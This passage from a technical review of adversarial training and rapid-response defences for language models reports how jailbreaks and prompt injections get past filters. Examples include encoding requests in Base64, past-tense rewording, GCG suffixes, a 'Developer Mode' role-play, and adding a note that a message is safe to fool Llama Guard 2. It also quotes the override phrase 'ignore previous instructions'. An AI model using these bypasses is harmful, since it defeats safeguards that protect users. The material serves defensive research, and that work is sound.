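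*MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) had earlier widened coverage in another way. In half of the training batches, a language model paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and MixAT then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. In the other half, it perturbs the plain request. The inner loop can then search around many wordings of the same request.

The MixAT paper tested models on 40 harmful behaviours, using direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak, and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the seven methods worked. On Llama 3 8B, 82.5% of behaviours were broken with embedding training alone and 25% with MixAT. On Qwen2.5 32B, the share fell from 82.5% to 7.5%. Paraphrases were the only jailbreaks used in training, yet the rewriting attack PAIR succeeded on only one of the 40 behaviours against the Llama model.

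The main remaining weakness was GCG, the search for meaningless suffixes that R2D2 also uses. GCG still broke 22.5% of behaviours on Llama. Adding some GCG attacks to the training lowered this to 2.5% and reduced the share broken by any attack to 15%, but training took about eight times as long. MixAT also made Llama much more cautious. The model answered 40% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98% before MixAT.

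Hu and colleagues later tested the GCG version of MixAT on Llama 3 8B. Four of their five attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, but the diffusion attack succeeded 77% of the time. The two papers used different requests and judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a model that had looked robust to seven kinds of attack failed badly against an eighth, which hardly anyone was using when Dékány and colleagues published.

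### Learning features of the attacks

Training on more attacks won't help if the model learns the wrong thing from them. Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompt injections and 1,000 harmless texts, and the phrase "ignore previous instructions" appears in 950 of the injections and 10 of the harmless texts. A model that rejects any text with this phrase classifies 1,940 of the 2,000 texts correctly, or 97%. But it hasn't learned who is entitled to give it instructions, so an attacker can get past it by leaving the phrase out.

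*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for such shortcuts using only harmless text. Prompt injections in training data usually come near the end of the input, after the user's request, so the researchers put two ordinary exam questions into one prompt. A Llama 3 model with StruQ, a defence that fine-tunes on examples of injections, refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. Before the fine-tuning, it refused the second question only 4% of the time.

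They also added words that are common in attacks to harmless prompts. These words had the largest effects on separate filters that screen the input. One filter, LakeraGuard, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of those with the added words. The fine-tuned models changed much less, and one rejected none of the altered prompts. The evidence that defended models rely on position is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rely on particular words.

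Li and colleagues measured how often models wrongly rejected text, but a model that rejects too much could still catch every attack. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) argues that the same shortcuts also let attacks through, because an injection without the usual signs looks like the harmless examples in the training data. The polite jailbreak requests that got past Xhonneux and colleagues' models are a similar case.

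Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an attack's position more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters against suffixes found by the GCG search, then ran the same search but put its output at the start of the text. No model, whatever its size, reliably resisted these attacks. The models may have failed because they learned to discount the end of a text, or only because their training included no attacks at the start. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

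The past-tense attack also has two possible explanations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain few refusals of past-tense requests, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. If the data lacks such refusals, the developer can add them. But if the model relies on a shortcut, training on more attacks of the same kind will only reinforce it, and the developer needs harmless examples that look like attacks. Li and colleagues propose adding such examples but haven't tested how much they would help.

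### The attacker's advantage of moving second

Even a model that has learned the right lesson from a wide range of attacks still faces attackers who choose their methods after seeing it. The developer stops searching for attacks when training ends, but after the release, attackers can keep searching against the final weights for as long as they like.

Attackers also need only one success. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of resisting each new attack idea, and the ideas succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of 200 ideas works is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Real ideas aren't independent, because many fail for the same reason, so this figure overstates the chance of success for 200 similar attempts. But an attacker can learn from each failure, which raises that chance.

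The number of possible attack ideas is also very large. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models an attacker who hides a harmful request by combining skills such as role-play, metaphor and fiction. It finds that the attacker has a built-in advantage and can often create more combinations than a defender can realistically monitor. With 40 such skills, there are 9,880 ways to choose three and 91,390 ways to choose four. The paper also derives an optimal defence for its model, but a defender who uses it is still at a disadvantage.

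In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The success rate was above 90% for most of them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Researchers have tested whether repeated rounds of adversarial training eventually stop every attack when one round isn't enough. They used programs that play the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Go should be an easy case to defend because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any human.

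Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo doesn't recognize as being in danger. KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. This was enough to stop the original attacker, but the attacker began to win again after the researchers trained it further against the updated program.

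In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds of adversarial training on the Go program KataGo. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to keep its general strength.

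The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, still won many games. The researchers also trained a new attacker separately, and it won 81% of games when the program considered 512 positions before each move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program.

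The nine rounds gave some protection. When the program considered 4,096 positions before each move, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games. But the ninth attacker won 42% of games even when the program considered 65,536 positions.

Almost all the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, differing in its size, its location and the stones inside it. These differences are minor to human players, and an amateur who understands the trick can defend against every variation. The program had trained on many forms of the ring over nine rounds and still had not learned the general rule. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new program with a different kind of neural network to test whether the original design caused the weakness, and an attacker using another ring beat it in 78% of games.

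The 2024 study's win rates don't predict how a language model would do after nine rounds. But a language model has a much harder task, because it must handle almost any text and stay helpful while resisting attacks.

### When robustness carries over

A serious counterargument is that many attacks have something in common, so a model trained on a broad enough set might resist new ones too. A jailbreak has to leave the harmful request clear enough for the model to answer it, so a model that reliably recognised such requests would not need to recognise each disguise.

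*AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives some support for this. The defence strengthens or weakens selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. The defended model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when its training included plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, and 96.58% when the training also included two families of jailbreak. Averages can hide a serious weakness, though. The image model had a 44.3% average but a union accuracy of 0.1%.

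The variety of the training attacks seems to matter too. *CHASE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker without jailbreak templates, and found that training a model against this attacker protected against a wider range of attacks than training on fixed templates did. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which aim every attack at a fixed harmful answer produce attacks too uniform to represent real jailbreaks. MixAT's success against PAIR is also consistent with this, since both rely on rewording the request.

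Howe and colleagues tested how well adversarial training protects classifiers against attacks increasingly unlike those in training. Classifiers of every size that had trained on GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST, a weaker method of finding suffixes. When the researchers moved the GCG text from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. None did well when the text was at the start of the input.

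Image classifiers show a similar pattern. An $\ell_\infty$-trained model from Dai and colleagues classified 59.4% of images correctly under $\ell_2$ attacks but only 6.3% under spatial distortion, neither of which it had trained on. Robustness seems to carry over to attacks that are weaker than the training attacks or work in much the same way, but defenders can't count on it against attacks that work differently. They often can't tell whether it will carry over to a new attack until they have tested the model.

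Partial carry-over still helps because it lowers a new attack's success rate while the defender prepares a fix. In the earlier example, with 1,000 attempts a day and a ten-day response, lowering the initial success rate from 40% to 20% would prevent 2,000 successful attacks before the fix is released.

Larger models may also help the defender. At each model size that Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computing power used for the attack. The attacker's advantage was even greater when the attack differed from the one used in training. But larger models took more computing power to attack, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more than defending it. These results come mostly from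 classifiers, so it isn't clear whether they would hold for a chatbot or an agent.

Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks on the Go program as to train it against them. Because the program needed comparatively little training to resist any one fixed attack, they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully robust. Nine rounds were too few to test this, and a larger test would need a much faster way to produce new attackers.

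## Temporary defences while the model is retrained

A defender can limit the damage from a new attack before the retrained model is ready. Within hours, the defender can add a filter on the model's inputs or outputs, write a rule based on the observed attack, or restrict what an agent may do. These measures don't change the model's weights, so the model remains just as vulnerable.

In the earlier example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a day, 40% succeed at first, and a retrained model released on day 10 lowers this to 4%. Suppose a filter goes live at the end of day 1 and lets 10% of attempts succeed until the release. The sum for the whole period becomes

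$$S = N\,\big[\,p_0 R_s + p_s (R-R_s) + p_1 (H-R)\,\big]$$

where $R_s$ is the day the filter goes live and $p_s$ is the success rate while it is in place. Attackers then succeed 400 times on day 1, 900 times over the next nine days and 800 times over the last 20. The total is 2,100, compared with 4,800 without the filter. Each extra day of retraining now costs 60 successful attacks instead of 360, so the defender can better afford to test the new model properly. All this depends on attackers not finding a way around the filter.

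### Rules and permission limits

The quickest fix is often to change the configuration. According to Gavish, Google keeps many of its rules for Gemini in Workspace in a central policy engine, where staff can add one that blocks text matching a certain pattern. This is faster than retraining a filter or the main model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, notes that such rules take little compute and are transparent, but depend on patterns chosen in advance.

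Permission limits restrict an agent's actions regardless of the text it reads. The planted email that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter would probably have failed if the user had needed to review and approve the letter first. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Gemini requires users to confirm risky actions, removes suspicious links and does not display images from outside addresses. Blocking these images prevents one form of data theft. An attacker can use an injection to make a model put private information into an image's web address, and loading the image then sends that information to the attacker.

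These limits can also stop legitimate work. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested DRIFT, a system that works out which actions a task allows and checks each of the agent's actions against them. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injections, DRIFT cut attack success from 49.0% to 3.7% and barely affected ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, which uses more changeable environments, it cut attack success from 33.0% to 2.1%, but the agent completed only 28.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.3%. DRIFT also did little against malicious users of a coding agent, who succeeded 90.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% without it.

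### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, turned the quick fix into a general strategy. They pointed out that attackers had broken even leading defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to resist every jailbreak in advance.

They protected three language models with Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads each prompt before the main model does. Their strongest method has four steps:

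1. **Observe.** The developer finds a jailbreak that worked. The paper assumes that a later review of the model's outputs can catch it, though too late to stop that answer.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and applies it to other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. **Update the filter.** The developer fine-tunes the filter on the jailbreaks and their variants, about 5,000 to 6,000 in all, and an equal number of harmless prompts.
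4. **Calibrate.** The developer adjusts the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

The researchers tested the filter against six jailbreak strategies. For each one, they tried new harmful requests with the same strategy, and then an altered version of the strategy that was not in the filter's training data. In one strategy, for example, the attacker encodes the request. The filter was trained on a Caesar cipher and numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

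Updating the filter with a single example of each strategy cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the altered versions. Attack success generally fell further with 5 and 25 examples. Averaged across both kinds of test, attacks against the filter updated with one example succeeded 12% of the time without variants and about 1.3% of the time with all 1,000 attempts at generating variants.

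Peng and colleagues compared four other ways to use the same examples. In one, a language model wrote pattern-matching rules, which cut attack success more than 15-fold on the same strategies after one example. On altered versions of those strategies, the rules lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned filter did.

The developer can respond only after a jailbreak has succeeded, so this method is a poor fit for cases where a single answer could do great harm. Its low rate of false alarms may be partly due to the test, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection.

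Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks around its weaknesses, and they leave this for further research. Their altered attacks were fixed in advance, so no attacker in the main tests was responding to the updated filter. One of their own attacks shows how a filter's weakness could be exploited. Llama Guard 2 is a language model, and they got past the original version by adding a note to each message saying it was safe.

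### What has followed

Later work has automated more of these steps. Anthropic takes much the same approach when it trains classifiers on variations of reported jailbreaks, as described earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate the first step, detecting the attack. Its small filter flags prompts that look unlike its training data and then trains on them. The filter needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new attack.

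Filters need updates. In Yang and colleagues' test, a newer Llama Guard filter caught 72% of plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

A defence that looks for unusual prompts misses attacks that look ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two kinds of misinformation written in plain language. Their own system, which has updated the filter sold by the security company Sangfor since April 2026, looks for clusters of unfamiliar subject matter in customer traffic. Staff also collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests and published research.

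Ming and colleagues report that staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Generating some 4,000 training cases takes five hours, checking them takes three, and training the filter takes six, for a total of 16 hours. A further corrective stage, when needed, adds eight hours. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These times exclude the time before the attack was noticed.

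The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. It failed twice on an attack in a less common language, and staff took over. It failed because the models that generate its training data are weak in such languages.

### Two systems that learn from attacks

Self-Evolving Defense, or SED, changes an agent's instructions without changing its weights. After each task, a judge model reads the full record of what the agent did. If the agent did something harmful, SED stores an account of the failure and writes up to three short policies from it. Each policy describes when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. SED groups related policies under more general ones. For each new task, SED adds at most three relevant policies, and the general ones above them, to the agent's instructions.

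One policy came from a jailbreak that instructed the model to enter an unrestricted "Developer Mode". Under this policy, the agent rejects the role-play but still helps with any harmless task inside it.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, SED lowered the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42%. Le and colleagues also ran two adaptive jailbreak attacks, which rewrite their prompts based on the defended model's responses. They compared SED with Llama Guard 3, which is a fixed filter, and with SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a prepared collection.

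| Model | Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
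| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED had the lowest rate in every row, but its lead over SafeHarbor was large mainly on the most vulnerable model. On Kimi K3, the lead was only two to three percentage points.

To measure how much continued learning helped, Le and colleagues ran one test in which SED stopped adding policies after the first 100 harmful requests. X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen policies and 9.4% when SED kept learning. Later attacks in this test resemble earlier ones because they use the same method on requests from the same benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that SED may do worse on attacks very different from those it has seen.

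*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) protects a model by rewriting suspicious requests. A classifier passes safe requests through to the main model and sends the others to a small guard model. The guard summarises the request, lists its risks and specifies what the main model may answer. Another model then scores the answer for safety from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8.5, the guard can try again, with the failed attempts included in its input.

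During training, EvoDefense stores each request with the guard's instructions, the answer, the score and a note on what to improve. It fine-tunes the guard on pairs of better and worse instructions. The protected model's weights never change, so the method also works on models the defender can reach only through an online service.

EvoDefense cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 29.4% to 8.4%. The attack prompts had been written against the undefended model. In tests on four smaller open models, where AutoDAN-Turbo could adapt to the defence, its success rate fell from 30.5–45.3% to 5.6–11.3%.

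EvoDefense comes closest to measuring a response to a new attack when it adds one, called TAP, to its training. On Gemini 3 Flash, TAP's success rate then fell from 10.3% to 3.1%, and two other attacks also succeeded less often. But in all these tests the guard was frozen and the stored examples were switched off, so the results show how well a trained guard works and give little evidence of how quickly it would learn in use.

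### Comparison with retraining

**Speed.** A rule or permission limit can take effect as soon as staff have written and checked it, and an SED policy can apply from the next task. Sangfor's filter takes most of a day. Retraining the main model takes longer, but work on a filter can shorten it because the same attack variants can be used to train the main model.

**False alarms.** Retraining can make a model refuse harmless requests, as in the past-tense experiment above, and so can temporary defences. When Le and colleagues gave an agent policies that SED had learned from attacks, the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 0% to 5.1% on one benchmark. Some harmless tasks include steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. When SED kept learning during such tasks, it wrote policies that blocked similar tasks.

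Training on harmless examples that resemble the attack can prevent much of this overblocking. Sangfor's original filter blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts. After training on both harmful and harmless role-play, it blocked 1.7%. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach for groups of cooperating agents. Its detector learns new attacks quickly but changes its model of normal behaviour slowly, so that attackers can't easily shift what it treats as normal.

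Small error rates also add up as a defender adds more filters. If three filters each block 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 3%.

A filter adds computation for as long as it runs, whereas a retrained model needs no more per request than the old one. On a set of coding tasks, Llama Guard 3 roughly quadrupled the number of tokens the agent used, because it checked every tool call. With SED, the agent used fewer tokens than with no defence, because it refused harmful tasks early. This reduction would be smaller in ordinary use, where harmful tasks are rarer. The count also excludes the tokens used by the judge, which read 1,424 completed tasks to find 96 failures. EvoDefense makes its extra model calls mainly on requests that its classifier flags.

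**Resistance to rewording.** Pattern rules are the easiest to evade by rewording, permission limits depend least on wording, and trained filters fall in between. These filters are often much smaller than the model they protect, so they may miss a disguise that the larger model can read. This may be why Base64 worked so well against Llama Guard. Attackers can also adapt to a retrained model, but retraining fixes the weakness in the model itself, so an attacker who gets past the filter still has to defeat the model.

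### When to withdraw a temporary defence

To decide when to remove a temporary defence, the defender can test the retrained model with the defence on and off, as Google does when it measures other changes. The defence can go if the new model meets two conditions:

- With the defence off, attacks succeed no more often than they did against the old model with the defence on.
- The attacks that the defence would still stop do less harm than the defence itself.

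The second condition can be written as

$$N\,(p_{\text{off}} - p_{\text{on}})\,h \;<\; M f c + r$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ and $p_{\text{on}}$ are the attack success rates against the new model without and with the defence, and $h$ is the harm from one successful attack. On the other side, $M$ is the number of harmless requests a day, $f$ is the share that the defence wrongly blocks, $c$ is the harm from blocking one, and $r$ is the daily running cost.

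Suppose attackers still make 1,000 attempts a day, and 4% succeed with the filter off and 3% with it on. The filter then stops 10 successful attacks a day. Suppose it also blocks 500 of 100,000 harmless requests a day, or 0.5%. Ignoring running costs, the defender should remove the filter unless one successful attack does more than 50 times as much harm as one wrongly blocked request. For attacks that could help someone build a weapon, the harm may be so great that the filter should stay permanently.

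The tests should include reworded attacks on the new model without the filter, because attackers may return to the old method once the filter is gone. They should also cover every other attack the filter has been stopping. Sangfor similarly requires each new version of its filter to score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and to lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The score counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

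After the defender stops the filter from blocking requests, the filter can keep running for a few weeks to record what it would have blocked. If the old attack returns and works, the defender can turn blocking back on immediately. Some permission limits should stay in any case, such as requiring an agent to ask the user before it sends money or deletes files. Asking takes a few seconds and also protects against undiscovered attacks.

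## Training against several attackers at once

A temporary defence gives the developer time to retrain the model, but the developer still has to choose which attackers to train against. A model trained only against the newest attacker may stay weak against the others. The developer can instead train one model against a set of attackers, and then has to decide how much weight to give each attacker.

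### Four objectives

Suppose the set contains $n$ attackers, and $A_i(x)$ is the altered input that attacker $i$ makes from $x$. The average objective gives every attacker equal weight:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta, A_i(x), y\big)\Big]$$

For each training example, the computer runs every attacker and trains the model on all the results. This is suitable when people use the attacks about equally often. Its weakness is that good results against three attackers can make up for a bad result against the fourth.

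The worst-case objective counts only the attacker that does the most damage to each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{i} L\big(\theta, A_i(x), y\big)\Big]$$

This protects against someone who tries several attacks on the same input and uses whichever works. Training still requires running every attacker, but it uses only one of the results. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed both objectives for image classifiers.

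A cheaper choice is to draw one attacker at random for each batch $B$ of training examples and run only that one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} L\big(\theta, A_i(x), y\big), \qquad i \text{ drawn with probability } p_i = \frac{1}{n}$$

Each of these updates is noisier than an update on the average objective, but over many batches they push the weights in the same direction and so give the same protection. MixAT works this way with two attackers, paraphrasing the request in half its batches and leaving it unchanged in the other half.

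The fourth objective also draws one attacker per batch, but it favours those that the model currently resists least:

$$p_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is a running average of the model's recent errors against attacker $i$. If the model fails 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the time against four attackers, it trains against them in 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of batches. If the first failure rate then falls to 10%, the four rates add up to 50%, and that attacker's share drops to 10/50, or 20%. This focuses training where the model is weak without running every attacker on every batch. But if no model can resist an attacker, the failure rate against it will stay high and it will keep taking up most of the training. Dai and colleagues, who credit this rule to Croce and Hein, used it for fine-tuning.

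An update against a single ten-step attacker takes 11 pairs of forward and backward passes, ten for the attack and one for the weights.

| Objective, with four ten-step attackers | Pairs of passes per update |
|---|---|
| Average | 44 (40 for the attacks, 4 for training on all the results) |
| Worst case | 41 (40 for the attacks, 1 for training), plus a few forward passes to compare the results |
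| Random draw | 11 |
| Draw weighted by failures | 11 |

For the average and worst-case objectives, the computation required grows in proportion to the number of attackers. Separate machines can run the four searches at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't change the total computation.

With language models, one slow attacker can account for nearly all the attack computation. R2D2's search through text takes about 128 times as many passes as an attack on the embeddings. If a worst-case objective included both, R2D2's search would take over 99% of the attack computation. Drawing one of the two at random would roughly halve the total, but the slow search would still account for almost all of it.

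*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes a middle course for images, called MSD. It runs a single search, and at each step it tries a small move of every attack type and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The model then trains on the single resulting image, which may combine several types of change. MSD still outperformed both the average and the worst-case objectives under Tramèr and Boneh's settings. It requires attacks that proceed by small steps, so it doesn't extend easily to attacks that rotate the image.

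### Average accuracy and union accuracy

The average and worst-case objectives optimize different measures of success, which can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose a developer tests two models on ten cases, numbered 1 to 10, under three attacks.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cases failed under attack A | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cases failed under attack B | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cases failed under attack C | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
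| Average accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Union accuracy | 40% | 70% |

Model X is more accurate than Model Y against each attack separately. But it fails on six of the ten cases under at least one attack, so its union accuracy is 40%. Model Y fails on the same three cases under every attack, so adding a second or third attack causes no further failures.

Which model is better depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker who picks one attack blindly and tries once succeeds 20% of the time against X and 30% against Y. Trying two different attacks raises the success rate against X to 40%, and trying all three raises it to 60%, while the rate against Y stays at 30%. Y is therefore better if the attacker can try at least two different attacks, which is usually possible with a chatbot or a model that anyone can download. X is better if each attacker has only one method and one try, for example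 because the operator closes an account after the first failed attempt.

Accuracy under each attack doesn't settle the union accuracy $U$, but it does limit it. If $f_i$ is the failure rate under attack $i$, then

$$1-\sum_{i} f_i \;\le\; U \;\le\; 1-\max_{i} f_i$$

Model X is at the bottom of this range because no two attacks break the same case, and Model Y is at the top because the attacks break exactly the same cases. The upper limit also means that one severe weakness is enough to make union accuracy very low. In the twelve-attack test described earlier, the model's accuracy under spatial distortion was 0.8%, so its union accuracy could not exceed 0.8%, however well it did under the other eleven attacks.

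### Results on four image attacks

Dai and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 against the four attack types described earlier: $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, recolouring and spatial distortion.

| Objective | Training time | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 61.09 hours | 84.3% | 54.18% | 37.44% |
| Average | 51.55 hours | 87.77% | 54.5% | 30.39% |
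| Random draw | 13.15 hours | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% |

The three models have almost the same average accuracy under attack, but their failures overlap to different degrees. The worst-case objective increased the overlap, which raised union accuracy by about seven points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by two to three and a half points.

The average objective looks like a poor bargain here. A random draw gave practically the same protection in about a quarter of the time. (The hours run only to the point in training where each model did best, which probably explains why the average objective took less time than the worst-case one despite needing more passes.)

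The choice between training on the worst case and training on a random draw is harder, because the worst case took another 48 hours to gain seven points. A defender under attack might reasonably release the randomly trained model first and replace it with the worst-case model two days later. For a large language model, the same ratio of training times might mean a difference of weeks.

None of these models is close to safe. The best of the three failed on more than 60% of images under at least one of the four attacks. Training against the whole set still helped a great deal, since a network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks alone had a union accuracy of about 1%.

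### Why robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

Some of the remaining failures may be unavoidable for a single model, because resisting one attack can require it to rely on information that another attack can change. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial task, sorting inputs into two classes.

Suppose each input has one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is usually +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative. Each weak clue averages +0.02 for the positive class and −0.02 for the negative, with much larger random noise. One weak clue is nearly useless alone, but the sum of all 10,000 gives the right class about 98% of the time.

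An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every clue by a small amount, say 0.04. This barely affects the strong clue, but it moves the average of every weak clue from +0.02 to −0.02. An $\ell_1$ attack can change the clues by a limited total amount, say 2. It can use all of this to turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but it can change the sum of the weak clues, which is typically about 200, by only 2. A model that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the $\ell_\infty$ attack and fails under the $\ell_1$ attack, and a model that relies on the weak clues does the opposite.

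Using both kinds of clue doesn't help. An input whose strong clue is positive and whose weak clues are negative on average could be a positive case after an $\ell_\infty$ attack or a negative case after an $\ell_1$ attack, and the model can't tell which. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove a nearly identical result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong clue among the weak ones.

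Real photographs are not built like this, and Tramèr and Boneh say such examples don't necessarily show that the problem is inevitable in practice. They measured a milder conflict on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, and one trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks classified 66.2% correctly under $\ell_1$ attacks. Without a conflict, one network could match both and reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. Networks trained with the worst-case objective reached 61.1%, and those trained with the average objective reached 59.4%.

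The five-point gap is small compared with the accuracy each specialist lost against attacks it wasn't trained on. The $\ell_\infty$ specialist had a union accuracy of only 16.4%. The $\ell_1$ specialist already had 53.1%, so adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to its training gained at most eight points. A developer who can train against only one attacker would benefit from checking which one gives the most protection against the rest.

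The network with a union accuracy of 61.1% had an average accuracy of 64.1%, only three points higher, so it mostly failed on the same images under both attacks, much as Model Y does. Both jointly trained networks classified every attacked training image correctly and made errors only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised the training images because they could not learn features robust to both attacks.

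An alternative is to train one specialist model for each attack and combine them, but Tramèr and Boneh warn that a combination of two such models may resist neither attack. Choosing the right specialist for each input can work if an attack leaves an obvious trace, such as the black corners of a rotated picture. However, an attacker who knows about the selection can try to remove or fake the trace.

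#### When the attackers in the set stop working

Training against several attackers failed for another reason on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together. The networks looked robust when tested with the training attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced their accuracy to about 50%.

Most pixels in these images are black, and the networks had learned to ignore any brightness below the $\ell_\infty$ limit. This does protect them from $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which can't brighten a black pixel past the limit, but $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks can brighten a few pixels well past it. Below the limit the gradient is zero, so following it doesn't reveal that brightening those pixels would help. As a result, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attackers used in training had stopped finding attacks that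 still existed.

Researchers call this gradient masking, and all four objectives are vulnerable to it. The weighted draw may make it worse, because an attacker that has stopped working looks like one the model has learned to resist, and so gets a smaller share of the training. A defender can guard against this by occasionally testing the model with a different search for the same type of attack.

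#### Blends of known attacks

An attacker can also blend two types of attack in the same image. Tramèr and Boneh gave an attacker a single budget to divide between two types, for example half the allowed rotation and half the allowed change in pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against both types classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, and 56.0% when it could blend them. On MNIST, blending lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Blending $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

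Union accuracy therefore covers only the attacks in the set, each used separately. An attacker can easily give a language model a translated request inside a role-play story, so developers should probably add such combined attacks to the training set as separate attackers.

### Overfitting to a trained opponent

The image attackers above adapt to the defender's current weights, but their method is fixed. When the attacker is also a trained model, the attacker and defender each develop behaviour that depends on the opponent they trained against.

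In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one attacker against a fixed defender. Its attacks were varied at first but later settled into a few patterns, whatever harmful request it started from, because those patterns worked and nothing in the training pushed it to find others. An attacker trained alongside a changing defender produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse, by a measure based on similarity of meaning.

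A defender that trains on such a narrow stream of attacks learns to resist those few patterns, and its success against them shows little about how it would handle others. Liu and colleagues report that defenders trained against a changing attacker did better on safety tests than defenders trained against a fixed one, by 65.5% on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks.

Letting both sides learn doesn't solve the problem by itself, because they can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a developer can train a model to resist either role-play or encoded text well, but not both, and the attack success rates are as follows.

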